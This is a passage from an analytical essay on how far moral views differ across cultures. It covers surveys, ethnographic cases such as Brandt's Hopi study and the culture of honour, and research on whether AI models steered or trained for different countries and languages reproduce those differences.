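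In many regions of Madagascar, for example, people distinguish between breaking a neighbour's bucket by accident and doing it deliberately, but they believe that incest brings crop failures and deaths whether or not the couple knew they were related. Western law similarly holds people liable for certain harms they neither intended nor foresaw.

Barrett and Saxe have the better interpretation, but the remaining differences are important. People in Los Angeles almost completely excused a man who poisoned a well with a chemical he reasonably believed was safe. In some of the other societies, people judged him nearly as harshly as if he had known it was poisonous. A survey that asked only whether poisoning wells is wrong might find no disagreement among these people.

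### How people divide money

Fairness is another shared value that people apply in very different ways. In the late 1990s, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. One player proposes how to split a sum of money with an anonymous second player. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer, so a first player who knew this would offer almost nothing.

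People did not typically behave that way in any of the societies, but their offers varied widely. The Machiguenga of Peru offered about a quarter of the money on average, the Tsimane of Bolivia a little over a third, the Aché of Paraguay about half, and the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia well over half. Responders differed too. The Machiguenga hardly ever refused a low offer, while the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea sometimes refused offers of more than half, perhaps because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation. Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where they had to cooperate beyond the family to make a living.

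Curry and colleagues cite this research as evidence that people in many cultures spontaneously choose equal shares. It does show that, but it shows just as clearly that a quarter can be a normal offer. A proposer who expects others to accept a quarter may offer it without thinking it fair, so we can't tell from the games how much of the variation in offers comes from different ideas of fairness.

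### How much the choice of acts matters

Adding acts that everyone condemns to a survey can make its measure of disagreement several times smaller. For example, the measured disagreement between Nigeria and Sweden would be much smaller if Pew had asked about the six acts in the earlier table plus 14 that nearly everyone in both countries condemns, such as killing a stranger for no reason.

| Nigeria and Sweden | Six acts from Pew | With 14 agreed acts added |
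|---|---|---|
| Average between-group gap | 53 points | 16 points |
| Majority reversals | 4 of 6 (67%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Extra disagreement between individuals, averaged over acts | 35 points | 11 points |

All three measures fall by 70 percent because the six original acts now make up only 30 percent of the list. The choice of 14 added acts is arbitrary, and no number would be neutral, because stealing can be counted as one act or split into stealing from a shop, from a friend and from an employer. With enough agreed acts on the list, the average gap between any two countries would approach zero, even though most Nigerians would still condemn abortion and most Swedes would not.

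A percentage of acts therefore means little without a reason for choosing which acts to count. To predict how often two AI systems would behave differently, a researcher would weight each act by how often it comes up in users' requests. The weights would also have to distinguish between cases of the same act, because two systems that would probably agree about an ordinary burglary might disagree about whether to give a brother an alibi for a theft.

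## Whether the differences come from values, facts or circumstances

Moral verdicts alone don't show why people disagree. The 91-point gap between Nigerians and Germans on homosexuality might exist because they care about different things. Or they might care about the same things but hold different beliefs about what God commands, or live in circumstances where the same conduct has worse consequences. Correcting a factual mistake may end a disagreement that rests on it, but it probably won't end a disagreement about what matters.

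A moral disagreement is fundamental if it would remain even if both sides agreed on all the relevant non-moral facts and reasoned without error. Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, adds that both sides must be impartial. Much of the philosophical interest in such disagreements comes from J. L. Mackie, who argued in 1977 that the variety of moral codes makes it hard to believe in objective moral truths. Moral realists, who believe in such truths, often answer that most disagreements would disappear if people knew more and reasoned better. The evidence that Mackie's supporters and the realists have collected is useful whether or not objective moral truths exist.

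### What else can produce a gap

Some people disagree about the death penalty because they have different beliefs about its effects, such as whether it deters murder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) treats this as an ordinary disagreement about evidence. Religious beliefs are harder to classify. Fitzpatrick counts unresolved religious questions as non-moral, so on this classification a believer who condemns divorce because God forbids it may disagree with an atheist only about a fact. The classification is coherent, but the two have no agreed way to settle that fact, so calling their dispute factual gives little reason to expect it to end.

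Circumstances can also lead people who share a principle to act or judge differently. Two societies might both hold that killing is permissible only in extreme conditions, but only one might face conditions extreme enough that parents kill newborns. Similarly, people who accept polygamy and people who reject it may each be judging it only for their own society, in which case they don't contradict each other.

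Pew names each act without describing the circumstances, so respondents may also have different acts in mind. "Gambling" could suggest a weekly lottery ticket to one person and losses that ruin a household to another. An Indian who condemns divorce may be picturing a wife left without an income, while a Swede may be picturing two people with salaries.

Finally, people's answers can differ more than their opinions do. Response style is a person's habit of using a scale the same way whatever the question, for example by agreeing readily or avoiding the extremes. It mostly affects ratings, such as the low scores Japanese respondents give themselves on nearly every moral foundation. Social desirability bias is people's tendency to give answers they expect others to approve of, and it can also affect simple verdicts.

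A little algebra shows how much hidden opinion a gap can withstand. Suppose a share p of a population really condemns an act, and a fraction m of everyone else pretends to. The share who tell the interviewer that they don't condemn it is then

(1 − p)(1 − m).

In Nigeria that share was 4 percent for homosexuality. If half of tolerant Nigerians hid their view, 8 percent would really be tolerant and 92 percent would condemn homosexuality. If half of disapproving Germans also hid their view, the true share condemning it in Germany would be 10 percent, and the gap between the two countries would still be 82 points. More than nine in ten tolerant Nigerians would have to be hiding their view for most Nigerians to be tolerant.

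The finding that the two countries' majorities disagree about alcohol is much less secure. Fifty-six percent of Nigerians said they condemned drinking. If only one in five of those who don't really condemn it had claimed to, the true figure would be 45 percent, and the majorities in both countries would be on the same side.

### Birds on a string

In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a moral disagreement that differences in factual belief couldn't explain. Most ethnographies contained too little about people's non-moral beliefs, so he did his own fieldwork among the Hopi of the American Southwest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* describes his best-known example. Hopi children sometimes caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that few survived for long. An informant told him, "Sometimes they get tired and die. Nobody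 objects to this."

Brandt asked whether the Hopi believed that animals feel no pain, or that suffering animals get a reward in the afterlife. They believed neither, so he concluded that the Hopi and white Americans had a "basic difference of attitude" toward animal suffering.

He had ruled out the most obvious factual explanations, but he may have missed others. It is also unclear how far apart the two groups were. Adults who don't object to a children's game may think it is fine, or they may think it is a little cruel but not worth a scolding. In the second case, they would share white Americans' disapproval but feel it less strongly.

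Michele Moody-Adams, another philosopher, objects more broadly that acts and words get their meaning from the culture around them, so an outsider can't be certain that the two sides are judging the same thing. On her view, no description of the game, however full, could prove that a Hopi and a white American disagree about it. She considers this difficulty "insuperable" for anyone who claims to have found an intractable disagreement between cultures.

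The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which the philosopher John Doris co-wrote, correctly replies that the objection would also prevent anyone from showing that cultures agree. If nobody can tell whether two cultures are judging the same act, the 961 approving passages that Curry and colleagues found in ethnographies are not evidence of agreement either. Her objection works better as advice to ask people what they think they are doing before deciding that they disagree about it.

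### Honour and insults

Doris and Alexandra Plakias looked for a case in a more familiar culture, where misunderstanding is less likely. Their 2008 chapter uses research by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who argue that white men in the American South still belong to a culture of honour, in which a man must answer an insult, if necessary with violence. Nisbett and Cohen trace this culture to settlers from remote, herding parts of Britain. Livestock is easy to steal, and where the law was weak, a reputation for retaliation protected it.

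In one of their experiments, the researchers sent hundreds of employers letters from a fictional job applicant, a hardworking 27-year-old from Michigan with a criminal conviction. In some letters he had stolen a car when his family needed money. In others he had killed a man in a fight, after the man boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In the 112 replies the researchers assessed, southern employers were more sympathetic and helpful toward the killer than northern ones were, but the two groups did not differ in how they treated the thief. One southern employer called the death "just an unfortunate incident" and invited the applicant to visit.

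In the other experiment, white male students at the University of Michigan walked down a narrow corridor, where a man working for the researchers bumped into some of them and called them an "asshole". The researchers compared saliva samples from before and after. Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by about 85 percent in insulted southerners and 35 percent in insulted northerners. Testosterone rose by about 14 percent in insulted southerners and 5 percent in insulted northerners. Among students who weren't insulted, southerners and northerners hardly differed.

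The hormone measurements show that southern students took the insult harder, but being angry isn't the same as judging that violence is right. Although the replies to the letters come closer to showing such a judgment, an employer can sympathise with a remorseful man without approving of what he did. Fitzpatrick reports that Brian Leiter, and separately Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser, objected that people in the two regions may differ only in how readily they forgive violence or how strongly they disapprove of it. The replies also come only from employers who chose to answer, and those appalled by the letter may have thrown it away.

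Nisbett and Cohen's surveys are better evidence of a moral difference. White southerners were more likely than northerners to call violence "extremely justified" in response to various affronts, and to say that a man who didn't respond violently was "not much of a man". Doris and Plakias argue that no factual dispute can explain this, since both regions agree about what counts as an insult. They probably do, but they may disagree about other relevant facts. A southerner may expect a man who lets an insult pass to suffer worse soon, while a northerner may expect the trouble to end there. Neither experiment measured these expectations.

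Fraser and Hauser think a study in the Mexican state of Chiapas is better evidence. Linda Abarbanell and Hauser found that rural Maya judged a harmful action no worse than a failure to act that caused the same harm. Maya in a nearby town and Western internet users judged the action substantially worse. The harm was the same in both versions, so different beliefs about the consequences probably don't explain the results. Barrett and colleagues similarly found that societies differ in how far they excuse accidents. Circumstances could still explain the Chiapas results, since failing to help might break a duty among neighbours who depend on each other to survive that strangers in a town don't owe one another.

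### The magistrate and the mob

Doris and Plakias's other case is an unpublished study by Kaiping Peng and colleagues, which is unusual because it checked some of the participants' factual beliefs. Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. In the story, the townspeople will riot and many will die unless the authorities punish someone at once. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The Americans tended to say this was wrong, while the Chinese tended to say it was right and that the townspeople were responsible for the man's punishment.

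The researchers then asked factual questions, including whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly. Doris and Plakias conclude that different views of the facts can't easily explain the disagreement. They also conclude that the participants were impartial, since they had no stake in an imaginary town.

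This is the best design of the three, but those two questions have obvious answers. Students could agree on both and still disagree about whether the town would discover the deception, or whether authorities who frame one man will stop at one. Robson (2022), in *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement*, also argues that the answers reflect partiality and other defects that ideal judges wouldn't have.

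Fitzpatrick points out that the Chinese students blamed the townspeople, which suggests that they too thought the man had suffered an injustice. On his reading, both groups valued individual liberty and social harmony but ranked them differently, and he thinks such a disagreement may trouble realists less than one over basic principles. The distinction hardly matters for predicting conduct, because two magistrates who ranked the same two values differently would still do opposite things to the innocent man.

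His main argument is that the studies don't meet the requirement that people reason without error. Most moral judgments are quick intuitions, which people base on norms they absorbed from those around them. Realists require something more demanding, often called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their verdicts on cases until the two fit together. Hardly anyone in these studies had done that, so their disagreement doesn't show what they would think if they had.

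Leiter looks instead at philosophers, who reflect professionally and still disagree about whether utilitarians or Kantians are right about what makes an action wrong. Derek Parfit had already suggested in 1984 that secular moral reasoning was young and that agreement might still come. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral disagreement notes that descriptions of the method are too vague to determine whether anyone has applied it competently, so confident estimates of how much disagreement would survive it seem premature. The part of the definition about reasoning without error is therefore more or less untestable at present.

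### Do liberals and conservatives just see different victims?

Unlike the philosophers' cases, the harm-based account is meant to explain a whole class of moral differences. According to moral foundations theory, people weight several basic concerns differently. Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, reject separate foundations and argue that people condemn an act when they see it as someone intentionally harming a vulnerable victim. If their account is correct, the political left and right share one central concern and disagree about who gets hurt, which seems much more like a disagreement about facts than about values.

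Everyone sees the harm in murder, so everyone condemns it. Where harm is ambiguous, as with masturbation, people differ in how harmful they think the act is, and so in how they judge it. *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, Schein and Gray's summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that liberals and conservatives both link concerns about impurity to harm.

Gray's group has since asked whom people consider vulnerable. *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* (Dolan, 2026) describes American studies led by Jake Womick and Emily Kubin. In a sample of 932 people and another of 1,832 religious Americans, liberals rated the environment and marginalised groups as more vulnerable than conservatives did. Conservatives gave higher ratings to powerful people, such as police officers, and to the divine. Yet people at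 both political extremes rated immigrants and transgender people as more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives, though they disagreed about how large the difference was.

These ratings also predicted moral judgments. When 400 participants judged six scenarios, such as students burning an American flag, the perceived vulnerability of the target predicted condemnation better than political orientation did. In a study of 484 people, vulnerability ratings predicted positions on the environment and marginalised groups much better than moral foundations scores did. An experiment with 506 people suggests that perceived vulnerability can change moral judgments. Participants read about a wealthy executive who refused to give money to a homeless person. Those who first wrote about how the executive might be vulnerable judged the refusal less harshly, and those who wrote about the homeless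 person's vulnerability judged it more harshly.

Daniela Goya-Tocchetto, one of the researchers, concludes in University at Buffalo School of Management's *Liberals and conservatives see different victims* (2026) that people's underlying values "aren't that different to begin with". The studies don't establish this. Participants in at least one of them rated how vulnerable each group was to "harm and mistreatment", and mistreatment means treating someone wrongly, so the rating already contains a moral judgment. Nor is there a fact about how easily a flag or a god gets hurt that a liberal could look up. People may call something vulnerable because they already care about it. The experiment shows that attention to a victim can shift a judgment, but not that liberals and conservatives would agree if they saw the same victims. (The samples were also mostly White and entirely American.)

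Moral foundations theorists have opposed reducing moral judgment to harm from the start. Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) agreed that people's perceptions of other minds are central to moral judgment, but called the harm-based theory's most interesting claims "almost assuredly wrong" because it ties condemnation so tightly to harm between persons. A later reply on the SPSP site raises the possibility that a theory that replaces many moral concepts with one is too good to be true. Haidt's best-known evidence against the harm-based theory is moral dumbfounding, in which people condemn an act such as consensual sex between siblings but can't say why. Schein and Gray answer that people automatically perceive harm even in acts that researchers designed to be harmless.

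That answer protects the theory but makes the idea of harm much broader. If harm is whatever people perceive as harm, including injury to the soul or the nation, then it covers most of what the other foundations were meant to describe, and people can still differ over which kinds of harm count. A critical letter in The Psychologist discusses a Hindu dietary rule that harm theorists explain as protecting a relative. It argues that even if they are right about this rule, it doesn't follow that every purity rule works that way, and that evidence from Americans can't show that the theory holds everywhere.

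The two sides sometimes disagree about what the data show, too. In a dispute over attitudes to genetically modified food, Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, concluded that perceived harm predicts moral judgment more directly than disgust does. They reported that perceived harm explained 24 to 30 times as much of the variation in people's preferences about regulation as disgust did. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2016), in *Gray & Schein's (2016) Objections Are Theoretically and Statistically Faulty*, reported that disgust still had twice the relative weight of risk in their own model. When perceived risk and disgust are correlated, different regressions can attribute very different shares of the variation to each.

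Two experiments suggest that both camps are partly right. When Voelkel and Brandt described harm to conservatives, conservatives condemned it more than liberals did, so it matters who the victim is. But they also found differences that the choice of target couldn't explain, and they propose that people differ in their moral values and are also loyal to their own side. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, gave 375 people arguments about nine moral issues. Arguments from care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while arguments from loyalty, authority and purity persuaded mainly conservatives, which would be odd if conservatives cared only about harm. The shared response to care and fairness gives some hope of agreement, at least on issues where those values favour one side.

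### How much of the gap could disappear?

Only a few of these explanations allow even a rough calculation. The next table applies them to gaps from Pew's survey and Voelkel and Brandt's questionnaire experiment. The row on hidden opinions is calculated from an assumption, not from measured data.

| Explanation | Comparison | Original gap | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious affiliation | Nigeria and Sweden on abortion, Christians only | 81 points | 78 points |
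| Hidden opinions | Nigeria and Germany on homosexuality, if half the tolerant Nigerians and half the disapproving Germans hid their view | 91 points | 82 points |
| Whom people picture | Very liberal and very conservative Americans on loyalty, if every item is about middle-class people | 1.3 scale points | 0.7 scale points |
| Whom people picture | The same groups on purity | 2.0 scale points | 1.6 scale points |

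Accounting for opinions that people hide would shrink the largest gap between countries by about a tenth, even under a generous assumption. Moderate gaps are less robust, especially on rating scales, though the drop on loyalty could be due to chance.

Religious affiliation has a small effect, but differences in religious belief could still account for most of the 81 points, because Christians in Nigeria and Sweden may believe very different things about what God wants. Matching people on belief by asking whether God forbids abortion would hardly separate the belief from the moral judgment, because someone who says yes has already come close to calling abortion wrong.

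Even a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from beliefs about consequences, or from circumstances, would be a guess. Disapproval of divorce in Kenya fell by 29 points in 12 years, so at least some verdicts can change, but Pew's figures can't show whether Kenyans changed their values, learned something or found that divorce had become easier to cope with. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to describe one act in full to people in several countries, record what they believe about its effects, correct any errors and ask them to judge the act again. Peng and colleagues did roughly the first two steps, for one invented case. Neither Pew nor the World Values Survey does this for the acts on which countries differ most.

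An AI system that serves a population's ethics would therefore need a policy on whether to adopt that population's beliefs as well as its values. It could adopt only the values and rely on its own view of the facts. Two systems that did this for different populations would probably differ less than two that also adopted their populations' beliefs. Correcting someone's mistake about whether executions deter murder seems compatible with serving her ethics. But if a system told a Nigerian Christian she was wrong about what God forbids, and then acted on that correction, she might not recognise the ethics it followed as hers.

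## AI systems built for or steered toward different publics

How far today's AI systems differ in their moral answers is a separate question from how far they would differ if each faithfully served a different population. Researchers can measure the first by asking the same questions of models from different countries, or of one model steered toward different publics. The second depends on what each population wants from an AI system, which may not match what its members tell pollsters about right and wrong. For example, someone who condemns gambling can still want a chatbot to explain the odds at poker.

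### What people want a chatbot to do

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the ideas in the resulting list overlapped with Anthropic's written principles, but the public's list put more weight on objectivity and impartiality than Anthropic's did. A model trained on the public's list was about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's and expressed similar political views, but it showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

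PRISM, released the next year, is a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries compared answers from 21 language models. Almost all the comparisons were in English, and more than 40 percent of participants were in the United States or Britain.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Each participant read 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably want different answers, ranked four responses to each, and explained the ranking. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave. The model's rankings agreed with participants' about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. The main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic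 content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The average agreement of 80 percent is less reassuring than it sounds, because everyone in the study could read English and OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the rules. OpenAI also gives no breakdown by country or politics, so some publics could agree much less than the average.

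In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria behind these rankings. Participants rated possible features of a response from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. The criteria often conflict. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to leave out moral and religious commentary, and another was to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women.

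To turn such lists into one policy, the researchers kept up to four highly rated criteria per request that didn't conflict. They acknowledge that this aggregation rule often favours the dominant views among their participants. One request came from a parent who wanted help talking to their child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One of the criteria kept for it was to affirm same-sex relationships "as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones". Nigerians would have been very unlikely to choose it. The researchers scored two GPT-5 models as meeting this criterion, but both also offered the parent a script with a blank for the family's own beliefs. Much of that script would have suited a family in Lagos as well as one in Berlin. Two systems can express opposite views of an act and still give similar help with a request about it.

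In a follow-up, 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries ranked fresh responses. Individuals preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time. The criteria matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75 percent of pairs, so, like a national majority's view, they described the group better than its individual members.

### Everyday requests in five countries

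*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger and more representative sample, with 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, recruited by the polling company YouGov. Each participant saw 20 of 60 ordinary requests, such as how to get over stage fright or what to buy for a five-year-old niece, and picked one of four responses. For most requests, two responses represented opposite ends of one axis of the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, and a third was balanced. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model.

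Preferences were similar across the five countries but varied widely within each. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the countries were similar because the requests were everyday and non-political, whereas the questions behind the cultural map include abortion and belief in God. If they are right, systems that faithfully reflect preferences in Brazil and France might hardly differ on most of what people ask a chatbot.

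But some of the variation within countries must be noise. About 14 of the 20 requests concerned the two axes, or seven per axis if they were evenly split. The main analysis also excluded every case where a participant chose the Llama default, which leaves roughly three to five choices per person on each axis. Scores run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a balanced answer. If everyone picked at random four times, their scores would have a standard deviation of 0.2, so even a population with no preferences would show a wide spread around 0.5.

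Leaving out the default also removed a difference between countries. Americans chose the default 61 percent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. It mostly expressed secular or self-expressive values, which Indians may have liked less. They may also have liked the writing less, especially the half who read it in Hindi.

Zhang and colleagues gave the same requests to 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several versions of Gemini and Llama. In English, nearly all the answers expressed secular-rational and self-expression values, a combination that matched 41 percent of the human participants' scores. In Hindi, some models shifted toward traditional and survival values.

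The researchers later published Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The set is more than eight times the size of PRISM.

### Asking a model to answer for a country

The easiest way to steer a model is to tell it which country to represent. Two studies from 2025 conclude that models prompted this way understate the differences between countries, though neither study is strong evidence about current systems.

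*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) compared models with World Values Survey answers from 55 countries and Pew's 2013 answers from 39. The researchers gave each model pairs of sentences, such as one stating that abortion in the United States is always justifiable and one stating that it is never justifiable, and recorded which sentence the model assigned the higher probability. The models' judgments varied less between countries than the survey answers did. The variance between countries was 0.075 in the World Values Survey, where no model exceeded 0.021 on the same topics, and 0.138 in Pew's data, where no model exceeded 0.032. The models also failed to identify which topics divide countries most.

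All five models have fewer than a billion parameters, and two are versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The sizes of the two variances are also hard to compare, because a difference between log-probabilities isn't naturally on the same scale as a survey answer. And the researchers entered missing survey answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which makes countries with many missing answers look stricter than they are.

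Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire to larger models from three places: Llama 3 from the United States, Mistral from Europe and Qwen 2.5 from China. Each model answered 50 times for each of the 19 countries that Atari and colleagues had surveyed. Münker concludes that the models flatten national differences, but the extent varied widely. Qwen 2.5 7B gave reliably different answers for different countries on 34 of the 36 items, Llama 3.1 8B on 21, and Mistral 7B on only 2.

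The study's measure of how far the models' answers were from each national profile is unreliable. It puts Llama 3.3 70B at a distance of 4.335 from Japanese answers, but two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can't be more than 4 apart. Across the models, the distance was largest for Japan, perhaps partly because of how Japanese respondents use the scale.

Newer models may respond better to such instructions. *Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which naming a country moved the answers of later models such as GPT-4o closer to that country's survey answers for 71 to 81 percent of countries. The models' answers could still differ a lot from the survey answers, but the improvement suggests that results from GPT-2 shouldn't be extended to current systems.

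### Training a model on one country's answers

A developer who wanted to serve Indians faithfully would probably train a model on what Indians think. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *PLURAL*, using data from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They used language models to turn the survey answers of 100 respondents in each of 20 countries into about 500,000 examples. Each example has a realistic request and two responses, one that the respondent would presumably favour and one they would reject.

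The examples kept most of the differences between countries. From respondents' original answers, a simple classifier could tell which of five countries they came from 89 percent of the time, where guessing would give 20 percent. From the generated examples it still managed 78 percent. (Countries overlap heavily on most single questions, as the low intraclass correlations showed, but small differences on dozens of questions add up to a recognisable national pattern.)

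Agarwal and colleagues then trained separate versions of Llama 3.1 8B for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They used direct preference optimization, which makes favoured responses more probable and rejected ones less so. They gave each version 900 dilemmas, such as whether bonuses should depend on merit. A second model scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions, and the researchers compared these scores with those of middle managers in the target country. Training reduced the average error by between 16 percent for Japan and 28 percent for India. Just telling the model where the user came from reduced it by 6 percent at most.

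Human evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also noticed the change, choosing the trained model's answer as more typical of their country than the original's 66 percent of the time, though the result for Brazil alone could be due to chance. The researchers had picked the requests on which the two models differed most, so the improvement would be harder to see in ordinary use.

Even so, the trained models differed from one another much less than the countries did. They kept only about 18 percent of the variation between national profiles, or 30 percent when the researchers instead trained them to imitate the favoured responses. If these figures are shares of variance, the typical gap between two models was 42 percent (√0.18) of the gap between two countries under the first method and 55 percent (√0.30) under the second.

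This is the best evidence that today's systems differ from each other less than faithful ones would, because the same study shows that the training data contained the differences and that training removed much of this variation. But the main experiments used a small model and measured broad cultural dimensions, some of which have little to do with morality. Larger models might keep more of the variation.

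### The same dilemma in six languages

A model might take on the morality of Hindi speakers just by answering in Hindi, even if its developers didn't intend it to. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The updated version covers 13 models with downloadable weights, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, and four sets of moral problems.

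The most useful set is UniMoral, for which native speakers of each language judged the dilemmas. The researchers scored each model's match with the majority verdict by weighted F1, where 1 is perfect. The match was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. If models adopted the morality of whatever language they were using, it should be about equally good in all six. Translation can't explain the differences, because UniMoral exists natively in each language. On a set of problems that Chinese annotators had judged, models did no better in Chinese than in Russian or English.

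Models' verdicts change with the language, but they often move away from what that language's speakers think. The models' weaker Hindi skills could be part of the reason. Whatever the cause, a difference between a model's English and Hindi answers is poor evidence of how English and Hindi speakers differ.

The explanations varied less than the verdicts. Farid and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning of Qwen3.5 27B, the best performer. Appeals to consequences were most common in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty were. They consider the Hindi result broadly consistent with research on South Asian morality. But models matched native verdicts worst in Hindi, so reasoning that sounds local doesn't guarantee a verdict that local people share.

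### The same verdict for different reasons

A system can also match people's verdicts without sharing their reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had people and models judge 500 short moral problems in English and, for three of the five types, choose their reasons from a list. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority 88 to 89 percent of the time, and the people agreed with one another 88 percent of the time.

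The people and the models differed more in their reasons. In one problem, someone refuses to pay at a toll booth because they have stolen the car. All the people and models rejected the excuse, but most of the people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. Across problems of this type, people chose "irrelevant" most often, at 38 percent, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57 percent of the time. People also mentioned promise-keeping more than the models did.

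How large this difference is depends on what one compares it with. For everyday wrongs, the moral principles that a person and a model selected overlapped by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two people overlapped by only 0.42, so the models were not much further from people than people were from one another. The three leading models, which come from three different companies, overlapped by 0.69. Their agreement with each other is the more striking result, and it suggests that they have learned much the same moral vocabulary. (All the annotators had a broadly Central European background, so the study can't show whose reasons the models share.)

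The reasons behind moral judgments matter because they guide a system in cases that no survey covered. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that predicting a population's judgments and deriving a judgment validly from moral principles are independent abilities. A system might correctly predict that most Indians condemn divorce but get their reasons wrong, and then give a woman whose husband beats her advice that few Indians would accept.

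### Models from China and the West

China and the United States have both produced leading AI models, which creates a natural experiment. If building a model in a country were enough to give it that country's ethics, Chinese and American models should differ roughly as Chinese and American people do.

Liu and colleagues compared more than 20 Chinese and Western models, including Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Claude and Llama, partly by checking them against survey answers from China and the United States. Western models leaned toward American values. Chinese developers put increasing emphasis on multilingual data, but neither group's models adapted reliably to different cultures. Both groups also gave unstable answers to moral dilemmas and represented young people poorly. Among the Western models, those from Mistral, a French company, matched survey answers much better than Llama 3 did.

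An earlier study they cite gave models from both sides dilemmas in which two good things conflicted. The models preferred truth to loyalty in 93 percent of cases and the community to the individual in 72 percent. Figures this lopsided leave little room for a national divide. If half the models had been Chinese, the two halves could have differed by at most 13 points on truth and loyalty. Münker's results don't show a clear effect of origin either, since the smaller Qwen model came closest to people's answers overall but the larger Qwen did worse than the larger Mistral.

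Developers have built models for specific regions, in languages including Hindi and Arabic. Agarwal and colleagues cite research that found regional models are often "fluent but foreign", meaning they write the local language well but still reflect American values.

Comparing AI models built for different publics is a poor way to measure how much those publics disagree, partly because law and company policy also shape the models' answers. Chinese rules in force since 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". If a Chinese model refuses to discuss a protest, this reflects what the law allows, and Chinese people may think something quite different. Western companies also set limits that their publics didn't vote on. The differences between models can therefore be larger or smaller than the differences between their publics.

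Shared training data has the opposite effect. Developers in both countries train on much of the same public web text, a large part of it in English, so Chinese models are trained partly on American writing. A better test would use questions that neither government restricts, such as what adult children owe their parents, and compare each model's answers with those of both publics. GPT-4o and its contemporaries are several generations old, so the comparison should be repeated on current models.

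### Why faithful systems would differ more

Models become alike partly through shared text and partly through how developers refine them. Developers usually have people choose between several of a model's answers, and people can't choose an answer that the model never offers. Zhang and colleagues had models write sets of four answers to everyday requests in the usual way. Only 15 percent of the sets contained an answer that expressed traditional values, and 30 percent contained one that expressed survival values. Asking for four answers with diverse values raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent.

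The researchers tried to fine-tune Llama models toward each of the four kinds of value, using requests from PRISM. When trained on PRISM's original answers, a model expressed the intended value more than the same model before fine-tuning only about half the time, no better than chance. Training on the more diverse answers raised this to about 70 to 90 percent. The models could already express traditional values before fine-tuning but rarely did so unprompted.

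Safety training may also limit how closely a model can match a public's views. Agarwal and colleagues found that their training hardly changed models on some dimensions, including equality between men and women. They suggest that matching some countries would have meant endorsing unequal rights to work, which models have learned not to do. A company might reasonably want to keep that limit, but its system would then not fully reflect the views of a public that disagrees.

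A simple formula shows how these pressures can hide a disagreement. Suppose that a share d of a model's answers condemn an act by default, that a share p of a country's people condemn it, and that training recovers a fraction k of the difference. The trained model then condemns the act in a share

d + k(p − d)

of its answers. Two models trained for different countries differ by k times the real gap. The table applies this to Pew's figures for Nigeria and Germany, with an invented default of 10 percent and the two values of k that the *PLURAL* results imply if they are shares of variance.

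| Share of answers that condemn the act | Faithful (k = 1) | k = 0.55 | k = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality, Nigerian model | 96% | 57% | 46% |
| Homosexuality, German model | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Drinking alcohol, Nigerian model | 56% | 35% | 29% |
| Drinking alcohol, German model | 11% | 11% | 10% |

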